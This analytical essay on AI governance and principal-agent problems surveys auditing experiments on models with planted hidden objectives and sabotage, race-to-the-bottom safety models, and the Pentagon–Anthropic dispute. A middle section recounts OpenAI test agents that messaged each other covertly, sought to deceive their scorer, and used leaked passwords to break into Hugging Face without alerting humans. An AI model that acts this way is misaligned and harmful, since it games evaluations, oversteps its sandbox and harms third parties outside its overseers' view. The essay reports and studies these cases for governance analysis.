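In July 2025 the Associated Press and others reported that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction in the prompt to do this. He guessed that Grok treated Musk's opinions as relevant because Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt. Kwon and colleagues seem to have this case in mind when they mention a model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

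This was hardly a secret loyalty by their definition, since users could watch Grok make the searches. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody planted it either. A model can apparently begin to defer to its owner just by learning who he is. If so, a client could vet every employee and still get a system that favours the owner.

### Auditors against planted objectives

To test whether auditors can find a hidden aim, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated judge used in training, even where the judge's preferences were mistaken (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model, and did not find it.

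The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that most outside auditors are in the same position as the team that failed. That is a good reason to give them more access, but the argument relies on the failure of a single team, which might have been unlucky or less skilled than the others. The successful teams also had genuine training data, and a chief executive who had made the system secretly loyal to himself could give the auditors a doctored copy.

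Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test and got more complicated results. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. They replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which they ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The investigator could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

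| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools for looking inside a model helped in some cases, but the investigator did best with tools that worked from outside. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiment, because the investigator had no access to the training data and often failed to use or understand the evidence its tools found. A skilled human team might have learned more from the same tools.

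Even the best result falls short of what a client needs. The investigator missed the hidden behaviour in about four runs out of ten. The second AI's prompts helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. They helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations, and hardly at all when researchers had also used the stronger of two methods to train those models not to confess. The scoring was also generous, because someone who receives ten guesses, nine of them wrong, still has to work out which one is right before accusing anybody.

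Human auditors still seem useful. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One researcher, helped by an automated auditing agent, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by coin toss. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they meant to do harm, but left this out of its overall report. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. A busy board member who relied on the report would have missed both.

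These saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so Treutlein and colleagues claim only that Anthropic's audit would catch a model that openly tried to sabotage the company. In September 2026, after its models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Pistillo and colleagues write that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave, such as Hacker-Opus.

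In the three planned experiments, the people who had planted the behaviour wanted to know whether auditors could find it. An executive with something to hide could limit the auditors' time, choose which model they saw, or change the model after they left.

### Which safeguards bind the head of a company

Bostrom suggested background checks, logged changes and independent monitors, and companies can add a rule that several people must approve any important change. These safeguards are much stronger against a technician than against the person he works for:

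| Safeguard | Technician | Senior researcher | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Useful before hiring | Weaker, since motives can change over the years | Only if the board orders them; a founder may never have had one |
| Logged changes | Strong, if he can't edit the log | Useful, if colleagues understand the entries | Only if someone outside his command keeps a copy |
| Approval by several people | Strong | Weaker, if the others defer to him | Only if he can't choose or dismiss them |
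| Independent monitors | Strong | Strong | Only if they report to someone who can overrule him |

How well the approval rule works depends heavily on who chooses the approvers. Suppose that one employee in twenty would approve a change that secretly favoured somebody. A technician who needs two signatures from people he didn't choose will get them one time in 400. A chief executive who can ask up to twenty employees will find two willing ones about 26 per cent of the time. But an employee who refuses might report him, so protection for whistleblowers may do more to stop him than the signatures.

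AI agents would make poor substitutes for the human approvers. A loyalty planted in a model will be in every copy of it, so ten copies would not be independent judges. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions, on the assumption that people may never be certain a model is free of planted loyalties. This is sensible, but a monitor that is a copy of the model it watches would share any loyalty planted in it.

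A client could test the human approvers too. Pistillo and colleagues suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals into the work and recording how often the approvers stop them, much as American airport authorities show baggage screeners images of fake weapons on their monitors. They found no published test of this kind on the people who review AI agents' work. Somebody other than the chief executive would have to run the test, since he could warn the approvers beforehand or withhold the results.

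State laws add little for now. According to Transformer, large developers must send California regular assessments of the risks from models they use internally, but the law sets no minimum standard for their safety practices. One science adviser reviews the assessments, and even the governor can't make a company act on them. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan.

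Bodies that don't answer to the chief executive, such as OpenAI's foundation and the directors whom Anthropic's trust appoints, could keep their own copy of the training logs, choose the auditors and receive their reports directly. Nothing public suggests that either does all of this. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders, has no such body, so a regulator or a large customer would have to keep the copy.

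## Can a developer who means well still build something dangerous?

A project could produce a dangerous system even if its leaders want what the client wants, no technician tampers with the training data, and everyone involved would be horrified by a disaster. The developers might take fewer precautions than they would like because they are racing a rival, or they might make a mistake.

### Trading safety for speed

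*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race could push teams to cut precautions even when they all want to avoid a disaster. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

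A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.8 while the other stays at 1, the first team wins 68 per cent of the time and its expected utility rises to 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.544. Its rival then has a reason to cut its own precautions, and so on.

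They stop when a further cut no longer pays. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain equals the loss when

s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives a value above 1, s is 1. In the example, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each team can expect only 0.25, half of what it would have had if both had been careful. Both teams would prefer the careful outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

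The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, as one would expect. More surprisingly, information also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak tries to compensate by skimping on precautions. With two teams and enmity e = 1, a team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/2, so a weak team with x = 0.2 takes almost no precautions.

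When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety at least Δ lower, which would earn it at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, and if the leader sets its safety any higher, the runner-up does better by overtaking. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.1 ahead therefore sets its safety at only 0.1.

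Extra teams can lower the risk. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

A developer's motives enter the model only through enmity, e. Developers who want humanity to have safe AI have an e close to 0 and take every precaution if they trust their rivals to provide it. If they are convinced that their rivals would misuse it, they have a high e and cut corners. Anthropic's reason for building AI, that less careful companies would otherwise lead, could therefore make a sincere developer take more risks.

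### What later models change

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster harms every team equally in this model. The paper adds a windfall clause, under which firms promise in advance to share any enormous profits. This promise should lower enmity, since losing to a rival who shares the prize is less bad.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds, in which a team that ignores safety moves faster and saves the cost of precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers will find out about a reckless team and refuse its products. If a reckless team works twice as fast as its careful rival and they divide the market in proportion to speed, the reckless team gets two thirds when nobody finds out, compared with half if it had been careful. Leaving aside the cost of precautions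 and the prize for finishing first, recklessness therefore lowers the team's expected market share once the chance of exposure exceeds one in four.

So outsiders could make a race safer by revealing how careful each company is, but more dangerous by revealing how capable each one is. Evaluators such as METR study both, so publishing their findings could have either effect.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes competitors reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices depended on their position in the race, what their opponent did and how the first round went. These findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who are risking everyone's lives.

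A developer in a race may be less deterred by a catastrophe that would hit everyone than by one that would hit only itself. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe cancels out of each developer's decision. If a rival's system would be just as dangerous, a developer faces the same catastrophe whoever wins, so its decision affects only who gets the prize.

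*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one careful company can reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that slowed all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1 per cent. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, while still letting them race, would reduce it only to 53.6 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down less than it does, so the risk falls by much less than under a common rule.

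These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research.

The two models also differ on the effect of openness. Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions, because neither has a lead that would let it take them without falling behind. The results differ because those teams can still win by skimping on safety, whereas Gan's companies give away any lead as soon as they gain it.

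Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the assumption that racing is in a developer's interest. They argue that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A developer who says "they will build it anyway" treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed. If those rivals are speeding up partly because of this developer, slowing down might achieve more than it expects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy.

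### A pledge, a letter and some pauses

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. If a model became dangerous in some specified way, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready.

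Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) doesn't mention pausing in its own announcement. It explains that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It adds that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

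The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also sets public goals that are not hard commitments, and promises a detailed risk report every three to six months.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Competition is a believable reason for the change, and the race model would predict such a change from a developer that cares about safety but also minds losing. But a developer that had stopped caring about safety could give the same reason. The pledge was also easy to make in 2023, when Anthropic was unlikely to have to keep it soon and stood to lose only its reputation by withdrawing it.

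On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison counts 1,324 signers, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said the world lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026), but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a pause.

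Szilard's petition had 70 signatures and never reached the president, whereas this letter had the support of people who run the companies. They could have slowed their own work without asking anyone. Their request for Washington's help is consistent with the situation described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in which no company can risk slowing down alone. The request would also suit a chief executive who wanted to look responsible without slowing down, though that seems an unlikely motive for most of the roughly 1,000 other signers.

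Yet two companies did pause some of their training that summer, at least briefly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and reported significant costs and delays. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

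The race model can't produce such a pause, because its teams choose their precautions once, before anything has gone wrong, whereas real developers can react to a warning. But OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and restarted the large run on 28 August, and both companies had obvious faults to fix. The pauses show that a developer may stop for a while after a public failure. Stopping for years because of a suspicion, while rivals carried on, would be much harder.

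### What OpenAI's agents did

The break-in began with ExploitGym, a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. In each task, an AI agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), for 198 of them, none of its models had ever given a correct answer.

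In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these tasks, each supposedly alone and without internet access. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave messages for the others by creating folders in a shared software store. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to an analysis of OpenAI's records (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

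Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate any flag without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper, and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained this way. They looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The next day agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

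All this gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got their flags. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already generated.

The investigators could study the agents' reasons because the models write out their reasoning as they work. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

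| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Passwords or computers that might be generally useful | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

(The table leaves out some less specific reasons, and an agent could have several. The researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.)

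The agents often recorded that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The attack could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting it. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the computers around them, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks that may have contributed to the attack. It also believes the agents learned to cooperate from other exercises where cooperation was part of the task. By rewarding the cheating, OpenAI made the same sort of mistake as a client whose bonuses reward speed at the expense of safety. This is mostly OpenAI's own account, because its agreement with the outside investigators didn't cover how the behaviour arose in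 training.

Staff also missed several chances to stop it. One team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to another such board, but they decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store after an outage, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and then resumed testing. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

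Competition may have played a part, since a company in less of a hurry might have investigated for longer before restarting. No public evidence shows that staff made those decisions for that reason, and OpenAI was running the tests as a precaution, to find out how dangerous its models were and what safeguards they needed. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment, meaning getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend, had failed as much as security had.

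### Does it matter who builds it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that a developer's intentions would hardly affect what a superintelligence did. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly like this:

1. A modern AI gets its aims from training, and nobody understands the result well enough to know what it will pursue later.
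2. Training for one thing tends to produce something else. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar, which people now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
3. A superintelligence would therefore probably want something its makers never intended. It would have little reason to keep people alive, and people couldn't stop it.
4. Nobody would get a second try. Methods that had worked on weaker systems would face their first real test on a system able to kill everyone.

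If this is right, finding better developers wouldn't help. A philanthropist and Bostrom's Dr. Eason would get much the same result, because neither would know how to make the machine serve the ends he chose. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere.

The opposing view is that motives decide how much a developer spends on safety and whether it stops when something looks wrong. Bostrom's hope for researchers with "the greater good at heart" depends on something like this, and so does Anthropic's case for having careful companies in the lead. It is also an assumption of the race model, in which a team that chooses total safety never causes a disaster.

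They disagree about whether a developer who tries much harder, using anything like present methods, can make a superintelligence much safer. Suppose the best available precautions would work with probability a, and a team takes them with probability s, so that its AI is safe with probability a × s. If a is 90 per cent, a developer who raises s from 0.5 to 1 cuts the risk by 45 percentage points. If a is 1 per cent, the same effort cuts the risk by only half a point, so it hardly matters how conscientious the developer is.

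The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence for both sides. Training produced behaviour that nobody intended, and most of the agents that joined the board during the attack took part, though they often recorded that it was out of bounds. But when OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Ordinary precautions would have made a large difference, and a more careful developer might have used them. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still doubt that the same precautions would hold against a system far more intelligent than the people who designed those precautions.

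Even on their view, motives matter in one way, since a developer who refuses to build a superintelligence can't cause this disaster. But one refusal achieves little if others carry on. Suppose five companies could build one, and each has an 80 per cent chance of stopping in time, independently of the rest. The chance that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. A client who made one of them certain to stop would raise that chance only to 41 per cent.

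## What if the client's own aims are the danger?

Suppose a client solves every problem described so far. Its developers want what it wants, nobody plants a secret loyalty, and the machine does exactly what they designed it to do. If the client is a dictator who wants to find and silence every critic, humanity would have been better off with a lazier or less loyal team. Solving Bostrom's first principal–agent problem means getting developers to carry out the client's wishes, so it helps a client achieve harmful aims as well as good ones.

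### The common good principle

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes the common good principle, a norm for clients as well as developers. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". He hopes that responsible people and organisations will adopt it voluntarily, and that governments will later write it into laws and treaties. Agreeing to it is easier early on, while nobody knows who will win or has a prize to give up.

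Bostrom's main example is the windfall clause, which also appears in the work on AI races. A firm that could keep up to $1 trillion of profit a year and made $1.5 trillion would give away $500 billion, or about $60 for each person alive. He suggests a similar rule for states, under which a country whose economy exceeded 90 per cent of the world's would share the excess.

A court could check whether a firm had kept a promise like that, but the principle by itself requires little of anyone. It doesn't specify who decides what benefits humanity or which ideals are widely shared. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals could sincerely claim that everyone would benefit from the peace that followed. Bostrom concedes that his wording is vague and would eventually need to become specific, verifiable requirements. Even the windfall clause shares out only money, so a firm could pay all it owed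 and still decide alone what the machine did.

### What the Pentagon asked for

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude, although both could have signed the common good principle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control.

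These limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. Hidden action is usually a problem for the client, but here it was also a problem for the developer.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

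On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national defence, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

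Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months. Hegseth said no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

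Anthropic's main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the government's measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. According to the economic models, a penalty that large is the right way to deter a dishonest developer, but it would deter an honest refusal equally well.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different laws. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* traces the second case. The results so far are these:

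| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit (federal appeals court in Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

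In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond beforehand and had stretched a law written for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic lost one constitutional claim about the president's powers and some claims against individual agencies. Lin said the department could still choose any AI supplier it liked.

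By then the government had largely stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit the company's moral views. This is also a fear of planted loyalty, but here the developer's motive would be conscience rather than ambition, as it was for Dr. Eason.

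The fear has some basis, given how often auditors miss hidden behaviour in experiments. According to Fortune (2026), government lawyers at a hearing in July called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department had trouble evaluating them. But the same argument would apply to any supplier that replaced Anthropic. Also, a company that planned to secretly sabotage the military would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

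The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. The majority saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the legal test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the court also relied on Claude's supposed refusals of government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved them.

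Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's repost of ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Lin asked why the government had acted, while the Washington judges held that Anthropic's reasons didn't matter and said they had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. The Washington approach would appeal to a client worried about hidden motives, because the client can act without knowing them. It also lets the client treat a developer that announces its limits much like one that might hide them.

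The second designation remains in force. The department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work, but other federal agencies can still use it. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

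### Who should set the limits?

The case for the government starts from the fact that voters can remove it. Nobody elected Amodei, and if his company can decide which lawful operations the army may carry out, then the next company can too, perhaps with worse values. There is also a practical worry about a supplier's limits getting in the way during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". (AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank aligned with Trump.)

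The case for the developer is that it knows how its system fails, and that "lawful" may be a weak limit. A new model can make an old kind of surveillance far more powerful in months, while Congress takes years to change a law. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), described to the D.C. Circuit the breadth of the data that the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. The executive is also the first to interpret the law, often in secret, so when it promises to do only what is lawful, it is partly promising to follow its own lawyers.

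Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The company's supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

A government can reasonably insist on unrestricted tools and buy them from somebody else, and a developer can reasonably decline to sell them. Most of the conflict arose because the government, after Anthropic refused, tried to cut it off from companies whose work had nothing to do with weapons. The conflict would be harder to resolve if the government needed a system and no other supplier had anything close to it. Then either the government would have to coerce the developer or the developer really would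 have a veto over national policy.

### Five possible clients

Choosing a different client might avoid that problem, if there were one that was both safe to obey and able to make the developer obey. For each candidate, it helps to ask who could dismiss the developer, who could dismiss the client, and what information wouldn't reach the client.

| Client | Who can dismiss the developer | Who can dismiss the client | Where information gets lost |
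|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Ministers or officials, by replacing a contractor or a laboratory director | Voters at elections; sometimes the legislature sooner | Between laboratory and officials, and behind official secrecy |
| International body | A council of member states | Nobody directly; members can withdraw or stop paying | Between the project and each government, then between governments and citizens |
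| Shareholders | The board they elect, if their shares carry enough votes | Nobody, though states can regulate or seize the company | In what the company chooses to disclose, and between investors and the funds that vote for them |
| Foundation | Its directors, through the company's board | Usually its own board; in serious cases a court or attorney general | Between the company's managers and part-time directors |
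| The public | Nobody directly; only governments acting for it | Nobody | At every step from voters to technician |

A national government looks best in the middle column, at least in a democracy, but an election can come too late. If the final climb to superintelligence took a year, as in Bostrom's example, and could begin at any time, the chance of an American presidential election during it would be only one in four. A president who gained a decisive strategic advantage might not need to hold the next election fairly. The Manhattan Project is a warning about the last column too, because most of Congress voted to fund the bomb without knowing about it.

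An international body would include more people, but its members might not agree on whether to stop the developer until it was too late. A foundation can be devoted to humanity, like the one that controls OpenAI, but it depends on its directors' character because outsiders can rarely remove them. Shareholders are numerous, though their influence depends on their wealth. The public is the only client whose aims can't conflict with the public's, but it is also the least able to give orders.

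### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

One response is to divide the client's role among so many owners and officials that no one of them can misuse the system alone. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies should build AGI while people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. His model has five elements:

1. Companies open their shares to investors from many countries, including rival powers.
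2. Governments make it harder for themselves to seize those companies, for example through laws, treaties and public pledges.
3. Companies strengthen their internal governance, perhaps with boards that meet more often and have their own resources for oversight.
4. The host government sets rules for responsible development, and may go as far as a partnership with the company.
5. States add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

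The model can have one leading company or several, and Bostrom doesn't say which is better. He thinks today's arrangements already roughly resemble it. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 brought them a little closer. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink government altogether.

Property and company law would hold up better than an institution designed for the purpose because courts, investors and officials already know these laws, and many powerful people would lose money if they collapsed. A new body would have to win the same loyalty just as the stakes became enormous. Bostrom compares this with multinational companies that build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts. They bring in prominent local families as co-investors, which gives those families a reason to protect the project.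 A foreign government with a large stake in an American company would also have somewhat less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

He also considers a technical protection. Several countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries sent signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would shut down if any six or more countries stayed silent. This would make it harder for Washington to seize the company, but it would also let a large enough coalition of foreign governments stop the company for worse reasons.

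Bostrom thinks the model could in effect give both the company and the government a veto, since each would have real power over the project. If each approved harmful projects half the time, and they decided independently, a quarter of those projects would go ahead. If the projects were national, they would need only the government's approval, so half would go ahead.

He also argues that wide shareholding is fairer than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they shared a national project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so than the national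 project. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the benefits further.

The comparison is closer than it sounds, and it depends on what one wants to share. A poor American might get a vote over the system through a national project, but she would get none through a stock market unless she could afford shares. The calculation also equates money with control, while Bostrom's illustration separates them. It has three kinds of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 90 per cent of the shares were of the first kind, 9 per cent of the second and 1 per cent of the third, the owners of the third kind would have about 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only illustrative and that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread.

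### Manhattan, CERN or Intelsat

Bostrom compares his model with three that others have proposed, including CERN and Intelsat. CERN is the European physics laboratory that its member states run jointly. Intelsat was a group of countries that built a worldwide satellite network, with each country's votes roughly in proportion to its investment and its use of the system.

| Model | Who would control it | What Bostrom sees in its favour | What he holds against it |
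|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | It could suppress competing projects, though he thinks his own model could too | It excludes about 96 per cent of humanity, needs huge public funding and risks concentrating power in the security services |
| CERN | Member states jointly | More equitable, and more acceptable to other great powers | Slow to set up, expensive, and hard to protect from spies among an international staff |
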